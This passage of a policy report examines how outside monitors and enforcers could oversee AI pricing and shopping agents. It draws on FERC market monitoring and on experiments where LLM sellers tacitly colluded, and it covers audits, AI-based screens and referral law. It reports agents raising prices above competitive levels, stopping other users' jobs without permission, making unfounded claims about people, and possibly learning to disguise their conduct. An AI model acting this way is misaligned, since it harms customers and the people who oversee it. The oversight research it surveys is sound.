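A competitive price is the closest equivalent to a reference level, and it works best for agents that sell a standard product. If Hilltop pays $110 wholesale for the grinder, a monitor can see that a price of $184 is well above the wholesale cost. But Hilltop also pays for storage, returns and advertising, and a shop with faster delivery can charge more without abusing anyone. The wholesale invoice therefore shows only the minimum a competitive price could be.

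The best benchmark for an agent's purchase is usually the cheapest equivalent offer it found. This comparison requires no cost data, but it does require a record of the offers the agent turned down. Someone also has to decide whether an offer is still equivalent if the same product would be delivered a week later.

Researchers who study pricing agents avoid having to estimate costs by simulating the market. They choose the costs and how customers respond to prices, so they can calculate the competitive price exactly and measure how far above it the agents' prices are.

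### Experiments on pricing agents

In the best-known early experiment, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) let simple learning algorithms set the prices of competing sellers. The algorithms used Q-learning, a method that tries out actions and records the profit that follows. They could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both raised their prices again.

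Other researchers questioned whether the algorithms were really colluding or had experimented too little. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that Q-learning needs long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit it, so few real sellers would want it.

In one experiment, two sellers each had an agent running on GPT-4, which needs no extra training. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It was instructed to maximize long-run profit and didn't know that its rival was also an AI. With costs scaled to $1 per unit, the competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist owning both sellers would have charged $1.92.

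The researchers ran 42 of these markets for 300 rounds each. In half of them, the instructions told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the rest, the instructions mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. A merchant could write either sentence without thinking about competition. Prices at the end averaged about $1.69 with the second set of instructions and were substantially higher with the first, in some runs even above the monopoly price.

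A repeat of the experiment in February 2026 used a much newer model, GPT-5.2, with the instructions about profitability. Prices averaged $1.79 over 21 runs, so the problem had persisted through two years of progress in AI.

Competing shops may well use models from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested 11 combinations of the cheapest models from four developers in a market with four sellers. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05. The last column of the table shows profit on a scale from 0 percent at the competitive level to 100 percent at the monopoly level.

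| Sellers | Average price | Profit above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers charged the most, and so many customers stopped buying that they earned less than competitive sellers would have. A monitor that checked only profits would clear them, even though they charged more than a monopolist would have. Monitors would therefore need to check prices as well.

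Profits can also be misleading about which seller raised prices. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and tended to raise prices across the market, but the Claude and DeepSeek agents then priced a few cents below it and took more of the sales. Gemini earned less than either of them, even though it did the most to raise the price. Eastern likewise profited from a price increase that Northern caused.

A monitor also cannot judge a market by which model its agents use. When all the agents used DeepSeek, half of the markets settled close to the competitive price and half well above it, though every run had the same instructions and customers. A single test of the model before release would have shown only one of these outcomes.

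Lee used small models with almost no reasoning, but the GPT-5.2 result suggests that stronger models have the same tendency. Both experiments leave out a lot, including new competitors that might enter the market when prices are high. There is also some evidence from real markets. Lee cites a study of German gas stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

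### Auditing a seller without knowing its costs

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that doesn't require knowing the competitive price or the seller's exact cost. It relies on the fact that a seller can usually earn more by undercutting rivals who keep prices high, so a seller that keeps passing up such gains isn't competing normally. In Lee's market, if all four sellers charged the monopoly price, one that cut its price to $1.50 would raise its profit for that round by about 70 percent.

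The audit has five steps:

1. The seller's software logs the price it posted in each round, how much it sold, and the probability it had given to every price it might have posted.
2. The auditor estimates how much the seller would have sold at other prices. Sales at rarely used prices get more weight, so a sale at a price with a 1 in 20 chance counts as 20 sales.
3. For each price the seller used, the auditor calculates whether replacing it with some other price every time would have earned more. The average gain the seller missed is its calibrated regret.
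4. The auditor repeats this for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest regret.
5. The auditor adds a margin for error. The seller passes if the result is below a set limit.

Suppose Hilltop shows a price of $184 to 1,000 visitors and $150 to another 1,000, chosen at random. It makes 40 sales at the higher price and 100 at the lower. The table leaves out the margin of error.

| Hilltop's cost per grinder | Profit at $184 | Profit at $150 | Gain missed at $184 |
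|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | $2,960 | $4,000 | $1,040 |
| $120 | $2,560 | $3,000 | $440 |
| $127 | $2,280 | $2,300 | $20 |

If the auditor knows a grinder costs between $105 and $120, Hilltop has missed a lot of profit and probably fails. If the range goes up to $130, Hilltop passes, because at about $127 both prices are equally good. A pass therefore means the seller's prices made sense for some plausible cost, which may not be its real one.

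*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows this weakness in a test on Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices. The audit caught them when the range of costs was narrow and accurate, but passed them when the range extended far above their true cost. The paper concludes that a regulator may have to investigate what costs are reasonable in each market. An agent monitor would then have to read Hilltop's invoices, much as an electricity monitor reads fuel bills.

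Failing the test is also ambiguous, because a seller can miss profits through incompetence. Lee's GPT sellers would presumably fail, although they seemed to be drifting rather than coordinating. Hartline and colleagues accept this because sellers can choose algorithms that pass. This is reasonable for a large retailer but hard on a small shop that bought its pricing agent.

The audit considers each price separately because a test that only compares the seller's earnings with what it would have earned by charging every customer the same price can miss some cases. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, a seller can recognize customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. Charging every customer the same price would not have earned more, so the simpler test would pass this seller. The audit detects that the seller would have earned more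 by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

The amount of data the audit needs is a bigger obstacle. If a seller chooses among five prices and gives each at least a 5 percent chance, the margin for error alone, under the 2024 paper's formula at 95 percent confidence, exceeds a tenth of the highest price until the seller has logged about 15 million rounds. If each visitor counts as a round and Hilltop gets 1,000 visitors a day, that takes more than 40 years. The formula is conservative and a better test might need much less data, but for now the audit suits only very large sellers.

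Language models add another difficulty because they normally state only a price, not a probability for every alternative. Many of Lee's Claude and Gemini agents also stopped changing their prices after the first 30 rounds, which leaves no evidence about what a lower price would have earned. The 2025 version no longer requires sellers to try every price, but it assumes the worst that the data allow about prices they never used, so an agent that never experiments could fail for lack of evidence.

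Still, needing data from only one seller is a big advantage for a monitor of online trade. The monitor could audit Hilltop even if the two other shops in Maya's search were in countries that refuse to cooperate. The audit also doesn't treat prices that rise together as proof of wrongdoing. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays, for example, and each of them can pass the audit.

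### The user's instructions

The obvious standard for judging an agent that works for a particular person is that person's instructions. Maya set a limit of $200, and software can check whether her agent stayed within it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used this approach in an experiment where AI assistants arranged group meals and trips. In each group, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of medication. A program then checked whether the final order or booking met that request.

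Broad instructions are much harder for a monitor to judge an agent against. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user surely doesn't want the agent to sell counterfeit goods, but never said so. A monitor would have to supply such unstated limits, perhaps from consumer law and the website's rules, and would then no longer really be measuring the agent against its instructions.

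Instructions also protect only the person who gave them. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, every seller's agent followed innocent instructions, and customers still overpaid. Adding a ban on collusion to the instructions may not help. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested pairs of AI sellers that chose how much to produce, and according to Lee, such a ban didn't reduce collusion but an outside enforcement mechanism did. So the monitor learns very little about how Hilltop's agent sets prices if its file tells it to obey competition law, but a lot if the file tells it to follow two rivals' price increases.

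### The agent's past conduct

A monitor could also compare an agent with its own history. If Maya's agent made 10 percent of its purchases from shops that pay commission last month and 40 percent this month, the monitor should find out why. People use reputation in the same way. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes reputation as a store of information about past actions, which helps clients who can't see what an agent is doing on their behalf.

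Comparing an agent's conduct with its past conduct can miss harm that was already present in the past. Late in Lee's experiment, Claude agents changed their prices in just 3 percent of rounds, usually after settling at a high price. A screen for sudden changes would not have flagged them. Reference levels based on past bids have a milder form of this problem.

Unlike a power plant, an AI agent can be copied overnight, so it is also unclear when an agent counts as a new one. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) note in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that a developer can copy or slightly alter an agent at almost no cost and present the result as a new agent with a clean record. A monitor could address this by attaching the record to the company that deploys the agent. Hilltop would then keep its record when it switched models, and the monitor could see whether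 Hilltop's conduct changed with the switch.

### Running the agent again

With an AI agent, it is possible to do something close to rerunning a past decision with one factor changed. Nobody can do this with Northern's manager to see whether the fake outage would still have happened without the coal plant. Fish and colleagues reset their markets to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. They did this 3,024 times. Prices rose by an average of about 4 cents on a product that cost $1 to make. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount.

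Suppose a monitor suspects that Maya's agent favored Hilltop because Hilltop pays commission. It could use this method to test that suspicion by running the purchase 100 times with the original information and 100 times with the commission removed. If the agent picked Hilltop 70 times in the first set and 40 times in the second, the commission almost certainly influenced it. This resembles the electricity monitors' impact test, but changes an instruction or fact instead of a bid. Of the four yardsticks, this method is the only one that gives a monitor more than it could get from a human trader.

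The method requires the developer to keep the exact version of the model, the full instructions, the agent's notes, the settings, and everything the agent read at the time, including web pages that have since changed. Developers retire models regularly, so a law would have to specify how long they must keep old ones. The developer would probably also have to run the tests itself, since it won't want to hand over the model.

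A single rerun can't show whether a change prevents a failure, because the same model can make different choices in the same situation. Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders and bookings that had failed to honor a user's request. Without any changes, 45.5 percent of the reruns succeeded with one Claude model, Opus 5, and 30.3 percent with another, Sonnet 5. When they allowed only one agent to complete the checkout, 47.4 percent of the Opus 5 reruns succeeded, barely more than without the change. Without the unchanged reruns for comparison, the restriction would have appeared to fix almost half of the failures.

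Repeating a task also can't show that a model's usual behavior is acceptable. If Hilltop's agent charges $184 in all 100 reruns, the monitor knows the price was no accident but still doesn't know whether it was fair. The monitor would have to change something, such as the instruction to follow rivals, and see whether the price fell.

Like the impact test, a rerun of one decision leaves out how rivals would have reacted. To find that out, a monitor would have to rerun the rivals' agents too, with help from those agents' developers. Large reruns are also expensive. Running all 74 scenarios in Paliskara and colleagues' published test set once, with teams of Opus 5 agents, meant processing about 3.4 billion tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. A monitor could afford this for serious cases but not for routine screening.

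### Harm that appears only across many agents

All four yardsticks can miss harm when no single agent has done anything unusual. An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates this effect. Groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete, and each agent's instructions contained a number. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. Across all the groups, the two conditions used the same set of instructions.

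With a model called Sol, agents sent about 74 percent of their requests to one option when they shared a number and about 73 percent when they didn't. But groups with a shared number completed an average of 5.12 of their eight jobs, compared with 7.25 for groups with different numbers. None of the 24 groups with a shared number finished all eight, while nine of the 24 with different numbers did. A monitor would have needed to know which agents were working together, because reading each agent's instructions separately or averaging the behavior of all agents would have revealed practically no difference.

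Paliskara and colleagues compared teams in which each agent worked for a different person with a single agent that served everyone. They did this in four settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging software changes, and group orders and bookings. In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the budget couldn't cover all their jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent.

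Many agents in the larger teams did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, but Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had better results for the group than runs of the same scenario without it, so screening for bad results would have flagged different runs than screening for bad behavior.

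In the group orders and bookings, the main problem seems to have been timing. The user's request nearly always went out to the agent that completed the order, but that agent had seen the message by checkout only about half to two-thirds of the time. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate of Opus 5 reruns from 45.5 to 73.1 percent. Here a monitor would do better to recommend a change to the platform than to look for an agent to blame.

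These teams failed to cooperate, whereas a market monitor worries more about sellers that collude. But several agents can also cause harm in a market without any agreement. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the same biases in shopping agents. If a marketplace learned that agents like Maya's favor the first result, and Hilltop learned that they rarely question a "limited offer," Maya could overpay even if the two companies never discussed it.

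### Outcome screens and message reviews

A monitor can look for this kind of harm in outcomes, such as prices and completed orders, or in what the agents write. Outcome screens can find collusion that involves no communication. The agents in the studies by Fish and colleagues and by Lee never exchanged messages, so a monitor that read only messages would have had no evidence to examine. But outcomes often have innocent explanations, such as a higher wholesale price.

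Reading agents' messages helps a monitor detect intentions and lies. If Hilltop's agent proposed a minimum price to a rival's agent, the monitor could find the proposal before any customer paid more. Paliskara and colleagues studied teams of Claude agents that arranged group orders and bookings. In more than half of the runs, an agent made unfounded claims about a person, which a monitor couldn't detect from the final order alone.

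Searching for suspicious words is a poor way to detect harmful conduct. Lee counted terms in the notes that agents wrote to themselves and found words like "collude" and "collusion" in 34 percent of DeepSeek's rounds and 0.1 percent of GPT's, yet prices were much higher in the all-GPT markets. Even a careful reader will have trouble with some messages, because agents also need to cooperate. Two sellers dividing a market by agreeing on who gets the next customer may write much the same messages as two assistants helpfully agreeing on who gets the early appointment.

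Idowu and colleagues describe how competition authorities combine the two approaches, using broad statistical screens to find suspicious cases and detailed audits to examine them. This order would also suit AI agents and limit how many private conversations a monitor reads. The monitor should also review a small random sample of messages, since a convincing lie may leave an outcome that looks normal. Agents may learn to disguise what they do, so a clean result from either method offers only limited reassurance.

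### AI systems as monitors

There will be far too many messages for people to read, so AI systems will have to do most of the reviewing. Researchers already use them this way. Paliskara and colleagues had Claude models decide whether an agent had permission to stop someone else's job and whether it had made up a claim. They didn't check these decisions against people's judgments, so the figures for interference and false claims are less certain than the results taken directly from the logs.

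Fish and colleagues measured the accuracy of a simple AI classifier that sorted sentences into those for and against starting a price war. It sorted all 14 test sentences correctly, but they had built it from eight of those sentences, so only six were new. Six correct answers out of six are compatible with a true error rate as high as 39 percent. This test was adequate for their research because they also used reruns to test whether such sentences changed prices. A monitor whose findings could lead to an investigation would need thousands of test cases labeled by people, including many difficult ones.

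Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, 1,000 of them harmful. A screen that catches 95 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest would raise 950 correct alarms and 19,980 false ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
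| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 flags, about 4.5 percent, are correct. At five minutes per flag, human review would take more than 1,700 hours. If the million actions were one day's activity, the monitor would need over 200 full-time reviewers. Automatically blocking every flagged action would stop about 21 harmless actions for each harmful one.

Catching more of the harmful actions would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, which would stay below 5 percent even if the screen caught all 1,000. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would raise the share to about 32 percent. The monitor could also put every flagged action through a second screen. If that screen had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 69 percent of the remaining flags would be correct, but it would miss about 48 more harmful actions.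 A second copy of the same model wouldn't raise the share this much, because it would tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

It may be better to count flags by company than to investigate each one. An honest seller whose agent makes 1,000 price changes would get about 20 false flags, and rarely more than 30. If 100 of the 1,000 changes were harmful, the seller would get about 113 flags and stand out, even though the monitor couldn't be sure about any single flag. But false flags don't always occur at random. A shop that sells portable generators may raise its prices before every hurricane because its suppliers do. The screen could flag the shop each time, so someone would still have to check its invoices.

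## Referring suspected violations to an enforcer

When a company's invoices don't explain its prices, an electricity monitor can do little more itself, because it can't fine anyone or make a trader testify under oath. FERC can do both, so the monitor sends it a referral, which is a formal, non-public report of a suspected violation.

### What counts as a violation

A monitor must make a referral whenever it has reason to believe that a "Market Violation" has occurred. FERC defines this term to cover violations of the tariff or of FERC's orders and rules, market manipulation, and "inappropriate dispatch" that raises substantial concerns about needless inefficiency. The last category mostly concerns the operator, which tells plants when to run.

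Using market power isn't on the list. Northern's fake outage in the first section would qualify, because telling the operator that a working plant is broken violates FERC's ban on false statements. Bidding $79 for a plant that costs $30 to run probably wouldn't qualify, although it earned Northern more, because the bid deceived nobody and was low enough to pass the conduct test.

A monitor that objects to the $79 bid can make a separate kind of referral for flaws in the market's rules. It sends the FERC office that handles market regulation a description of the flaw, its consequences and a rule change that could fix it. It can keep studying the flaw and must tell FERC what it learns. If wider publication could show traders how to exploit the flaw, the monitor may tell only FERC and the operator.

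### How a referral works

The monitor needs "sufficient credible information" to justify an investigation, not proof of a violation. For Northern's outage, that might be the outage report, operating logs that show no fault, and the extra $20,000 that the coal plant earned. Requiring more would make little sense, because the best evidence is often in emails and testimony that only FERC can compel. But companies would be exposed to a federal investigation whenever a screen flagged them if the standard were lower. Monitors can raise weaker suspicions informally with FERC's staff, including by phone.

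A referral must be in writing and must name the company, the dates, the rule and the conduct that broke it, and say whether the conduct is continuing. It must also describe the effect on the market, with a dollar estimate if the monitor has one. If the monitor alleges manipulation, the referral must explain how it affected prices, market conditions or rules. Having to cite a particular rule discourages monitors from reporting a company just for making a lot of money in a shortage.

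Keeping referrals secret protects the evidence and the many companies that turn out to be innocent. After a monitor referred the power company Terra-Gen, FERC's staff ordered the company to preserve its records, McGuireWoods reports. A public accusation would have given Terra-Gen time to delete them before the order.

Once a monitor has enough information for a referral, it must refer the case to FERC immediately and stop acting on it independently. It may investigate further only if FERC tells it to. It must still answer FERC's questions and pass on anything relevant it learns, and it can keep watching for repeat offenses, which count as new violations. Handing over the case keeps two sets of investigators from interfering with each other, and it leaves the questioning of suspects to an agency whose powers and procedures are set by law. The drawback is that the people who know the market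 best stop working on the case unless FERC asks for their help.

### What happens to the referrals

FERC received 22 referrals from monitors in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. According to FERC, 16 led to new investigations, and its staff closed one after a preliminary inquiry. The other five were presumably still under review when the year ended.

FERC's own surveillance staff start with many more cases and discard nearly all of them.

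| Fiscal year 2025 | Electricity | Natural gas |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance reviews | 1,920 | 1,780 |
| Inquiries opened | 36 | 24 |
| Cases sent to FERC's investigators | 10 | 1 |

Monitors' referrals do better because monitors have already dropped the weak cases. FERC also assigns staff to keep in regular contact with each market's monitor, so before writing a referral, a monitor probably has a good idea of which cases FERC will take up.

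FERC opened 24 investigations that year, compared with 30 the year before and 19 the year before that. It settled 11 for a total of $36.57 million and closed 17 without action. Before seeking a settlement, its staff show the company their preliminary findings and the evidence they collected from others, and the company can reply.

Four settlements that FERC lists as examples of monitors' referrals show what a typical success looks like.

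| Company | Alleged conduct | Penalty | Repaid to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonoran West | Gave California's operator inaccurate data on state of charge and outages | $1,000,000 | $2,877,418 |
| Cordova | Didn't offer power it had promised to PJM, and misreported its plant's availability | $370,000 | $1,964,436 |
| Stronghold | Held back power from PJM to mine cryptocurrency | $741,365 | $678,635 |
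| GenOn | Didn't offer the available output of eight units to PJM | $390,000 | $172,306 |

In each of these settlements, FERC alleged that the company had not offered its power or reported accurate data as the tariff required, so FERC did not have to prove a scheme. At least 19 of the 22 referrals in 2025 involved a possible tariff violation, while at least 11 involved possible manipulation and at least eight possible false statements.

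Some cases are much larger. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient to pay about $1.1 billion. Markets had paid the company for reducing electricity demand through efficient appliances and similar products. FERC found that it had merely bought sales records from retailers and manufacturers, for pennies or less apiece, and claimed credit for energy savings it had no part in. FERC began investigating in May 2021, almost five years before the order, after referrals from the monitors of both PJM and the Midwest's market, according to the National Law Review.

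When FERC announced its 20th annual enforcement report, it emphasized protecting consumers from fraud and manipulation that raise energy costs, but its records show that manipulation is hard to prove.

### Why cases fail

At least 12 of the 17 investigations that FERC closed without action in fiscal year 2025 had begun with a monitor's referral. In four of the 12, including the dispute over documents that an operator withheld from its monitor, FERC's staff found too little evidence that anyone had acted deliberately. In another four, the evidence of a violation was insufficient for other reasons. In the remaining four, the staff used their discretion to close the case.

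One of the cases that failed for lack of intent closely resembled Northern's. A company had offered power from a wind farm at too high a price in an area with limited transmission to the rest of the grid, and the monitor suspected it of withholding power to benefit its other assets. FERC's staff read the company's documents, took sworn testimony and concluded that the high offers were a mistake. In another case, a company that owned power lines had lowered their rated capacity while holding financial rights that gained from congestion. The staff considered the company's explanations and records from the time, and again found too little evidence of intent.

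In the discretionary cases, by contrast, one generator had recorded an outage incorrectly because the operator told it to, even though the generator thought the advice was wrong. Another had already paid such large penalties for failing to deliver power that it had to remove executives and raise money to avoid bankruptcy. A third paid back everything it had gained from misreporting outages and fixed its reporting.

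Even the referral that FERC closed without an investigation had some effect. A monitor had accused its operator of breaking the tariff by ordering plants to run before the bidding deadline and then paying them based on bids they updated later. FERC's staff found that the operator had acted to keep the grid reliable and that the new bids reflected the plants' costs. After the inquiry began, the operator started working on rule changes.

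Companies also resist admitting intent when they settle. Terra-Gen admitted breaking the tariff and making misleading statements, but neither admitted nor denied manipulation. Cordova and Stronghold likewise admitted violating market rules, according to FERC's *all civil penalty actions 2025*. FERC's staff accused Voltus of signing up electricity customers for a demand reduction program without their knowledge. Voltus agreed to pay $18 million but admitted no violation, and its co-founder Gregg Dixon agreed to pay another $1 million and leave the board.

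### JPMorgan, from screen to settlement

The best-known manipulation case to come from monitors' referrals ended in 2013. When JPMorgan bought the bank Bear Stearns in 2008, it acquired the right to sell the output of several old gas plants in Southern California. The plants were expensive to run and made little money at market prices. Between September 2010 and November 2012, JPMorgan's energy trading company submitted bids that the operator's software ranked as cheap but that led to large uplift payments on top of the market price.

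A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose a plant has to produce at least 100 MW whenever it is on. This costs $4,000 an hour, but the rules let the company register up to twice its actual cost, so it registers $8,000. It bids minus $30 per MWh for another 100 MW, which means it offers to pay the operator $3,000 an hour to take that power. The full 200 MW then seems to cost $5,000 an hour, or $25 per MWh. The market price is $35 per MWh, so the software schedules the plant for the next day.

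The next day, the company bids a very high price for the second 100 MW, and the operator cuts the plant back to its minimum. The plant produces power worth $3,500 an hour, and the operator adds $4,500 in uplift to cover the registered cost of $8,000. The company profits by $4,000 an hour on a plant that would have lost $500 an hour if paid only the market price.

California's monitor noticed the unusual bids and payments and questioned the company. The operator closed the first loophole with an emergency rule change in March 2011, but the company began using others. The monitors in California and the Midwest both referred the company to FERC, which opened an investigation in 2011. FERC's investigators eventually counted 12 strategies.

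JPMorgan also resisted the California monitor's requests for data. In November 2012 FERC found that the company had made misleading statements in that dispute, and suspended the company's right to sell electricity at market prices for six months from April 2013. In July 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million in profits, a total of $410 million. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied violations.

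The bids were strong evidence of intent, because they made little sense without the uplift. The rule change also mattered, because a company might come across a generous payment by luck, but finding a new way to collect it each time the operator closes the old one is harder to excuse. FERC could also obtain internal documents that the monitor could not have found in the bids.

### Filing a complaint instead

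A monitor can also file a public complaint under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets anyone argue that a wholesale rate or market rule is unjust or unreasonable. In 2019, FERC upheld the right of PJM's monitor to file such complaints. In February of that year, the monitor had filed one about PJM's limit on bids to supply capacity. PJM had assumed 30 emergency hours a year, far more than the grid was experiencing, so the limit let sellers bid too high. FERC agreed with the monitor in 2021, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2023.

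A complaint doesn't lead to a penalty, but FERC has to answer it with a public order that the losing side can challenge in court. FERC's staff can close a referral without telling the public which company it concerned. The option to file a complaint therefore gives a monitor some protection against an enforcer that doesn't want to act. However, the monitor has to stop acting independently after a referral, which presumably prevents it from pursuing the same violation both ways.

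Complaints can also take years to resolve. In May 2015, three complaints challenged the results of a capacity auction in the Midwest in which the power company Dynegy was a major seller. A court sent FERC's decisions back to it in 2021, and Dynegy agreed to pay $38 million in 2025.

### Who would receive a referral about an AI agent

In the United States, an agent monitor that suspected Hilltop's pricing agent of colluding with another shop's could write to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law. The FTC also acts against deceptive business practices, so the monitor could write to it about an agent that secretly steered Maya toward shops paying commission. State attorneys general enforce similar laws. All of them accept tips from the public, so a monitor wouldn't need a new law just to send one.

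A monitor of AI agents would have a much weaker relationship with the FTC than market monitors have with FERC. FERC has a staff contact for each market and a rule specifying what monitors should send. The FTC covers most of the economy, so a referral about coffee grinders would compete for attention with cases about drug prices and data breaches. The monitor would also need legal permission to share developers' private logs, which US law doesn't clearly provide.

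The European Union has more bodies that could receive a referral. The European Commission and national competition authorities handle collusion, national consumer authorities handle misleading sales practices, and the Commission's AI Office handles breaches of the AI Act by developers of general-purpose models. One suspicious purchase could concern all three kinds of enforcer. The AI Office is the most likely to have the agent's records, but it apparently couldn't use them for a price-fixing case.

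The low standard of proof and the secrecy would carry over to AI agents unchanged. The duty to stop investigating would have to change, and should begin only when an enforcer accepts the referral, because no enforcer has promised to take the case. If the monitor stopped as soon as it wrote to the FTC, and the FTC was busy, nobody would be investigating Hilltop. The monitor would also need the power to order a developer to keep its records in the meantime, since prompts may be kept for only days and the developer may retire the model.

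### What companies already have to report

Several laws require AI companies to report serious incidents, but the duty falls on the company responsible for the system.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Recipient and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developer | Serious incidents | AI Office, without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Company that supplies the system | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights law | National authority, normally within 15 days |
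| California's frontier AI law | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, such as deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model | State emergency office, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers | Safety incidents | State office, within 72 hours |

The EU's high-risk category leaves out ordinary shopping, and lawmakers have postponed most of the category's requirements. None of these laws lists high prices or collusion as an incident. If a developer discovered that thousands of its users' pricing agents were matching each other's price increases, these laws would apparently not require it to tell anyone.

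California's law is the most useful precedent for an outside monitor, because it requires the emergency office to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. Extending the law to market conduct would require a new definition of an incident and a different recipient for the reports, since an emergency office has no reason to know much about pricing. Self-reporting would still miss cases that a company doesn't notice or would prefer to hide, which is a large part of why electricity markets have monitors.

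### Which rule the agent broke

A referral to FERC usually cites the tariff, but an online shop has no tariff. The general laws that apply to the shop cover some kinds of harm by AI agents much better than others.

Existing law covers steering fairly well. If a developer says its agent finds the best deal but the agent favors shops that pay commission, the FTC can call the claim deceptive without proving that the developer meant to deceive. EU consumer law also restricts undisclosed paid placement in search results.

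Collusion is harder because the main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, prohibits price fixing only if there is an agreement. EU law requires an agreement or other coordination between companies. Competitors may generally watch each other's prices and respond independently, even if everyone ends up charging more. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, the pricing agents never communicated, so a prosecutor would struggle to find an agreement.

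The law does work when people make the agreement and software carries it out. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters through Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers. They had agreed on prices and used pricing algorithms to keep to them. The evidence of an agreement came from the people involved.

A California law in force since January 2026 goes a little further. It restricts pricing algorithms that two or more companies use and that draw on competitors' data, when the algorithm is part of an agreement to restrain trade or when someone pressures a company to adopt its prices. The law could apply to a software vendor that coordinated Hilltop and its rivals, but probably not to two separate agents that learned from public prices to follow each other.

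### Intent when the actor is software

Suppose Hilltop tells its agent to maximize long-run profit, and the agent learns that matching a rival's price increases earns more than undercutting them. Customers overpay, but nobody planned it. The developer built a general-purpose tool and has never heard of Hilltop, and the owners of Hilltop and its rival both wanted to spend less time on pricing.

An investigator can't solve this by treating the agent's reasoning as Hilltop's. A note in the agent's log such as "avoid starting a price war" is good evidence of why the agent raised the price, but Hilltop's owner may never have read it. FERC's staff cleared the wind farm's owner after questioning its employees under oath, whereas questioning Hilltop's owner might establish only that the owner knew nothing.

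Other areas of law often hold a company responsible for its software anyway. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about a discount, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, companies that develop or use AI can't defend themselves in California's civil courts by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But a plaintiff must still prove any agreement or intent that a particular law requires.

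One way for lawmakers to make up for missing intent is to accept proof of recklessness, as FERC's manipulation rule does. A monitor could warn Hilltop that its agent was following a rival's increases, and if Hilltop then changed nothing, it could no longer claim ignorance. Warnings would suit small shops, which might not understand what their software was doing. But a warning would also tip off a guilty company, so the monitor would have to secure the records first.

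A law can also define the offense by its effect. The EU's energy trading law counts an order as manipulation if it is likely to give a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, whatever the trader intended. That would cover an agent that posted fake offers, but not Hilltop's $184 price, which is real and available to any customer.

The most promising approach is probably to write specific duties for sellers that use pricing agents, as the tariff does for power companies. For example, a law could require large sellers to keep pricing records and pass an audit like the one Hartline and colleagues propose, or it could ban instructions to match a named competitor's price increases. An agent could break such a rule without anyone intending it, just as a power company can break a tariff through poor training. FERC's record suggests that enforcement need not be harsh, because its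 staff often drop cases against companies that made an honest mistake and repaid the money. Enforcing the rules this way would require an enforcer with similar discretion and enough staff to use it well.

### A specimen referral

Suppose an agent monitor can read the marketplace's records and run queries at the developer of Hilltop's agent. It can only record the public prices of Brookside, one of the two shops in Maya's search that sell through their own websites. The monitor decides to refer both Hilltop and Brookside, using the fields that FERC requires.

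| FERC's field | What the monitor can write | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it | Hilltop and Brookside, with contact details | The developer of Brookside's agent |
| When, and whether it is continuing | Since October 5, 2026, and continuing | Nothing |
| Rule violated | Possibly the Sherman Act | Any evidence of an agreement |
| Specific conduct | Brookside raised its price five times in a week, from $150 to $189. Hilltop followed within an hour each time and stopped at $184. Neither has cut its price since | Brookside's instructions to its agent |
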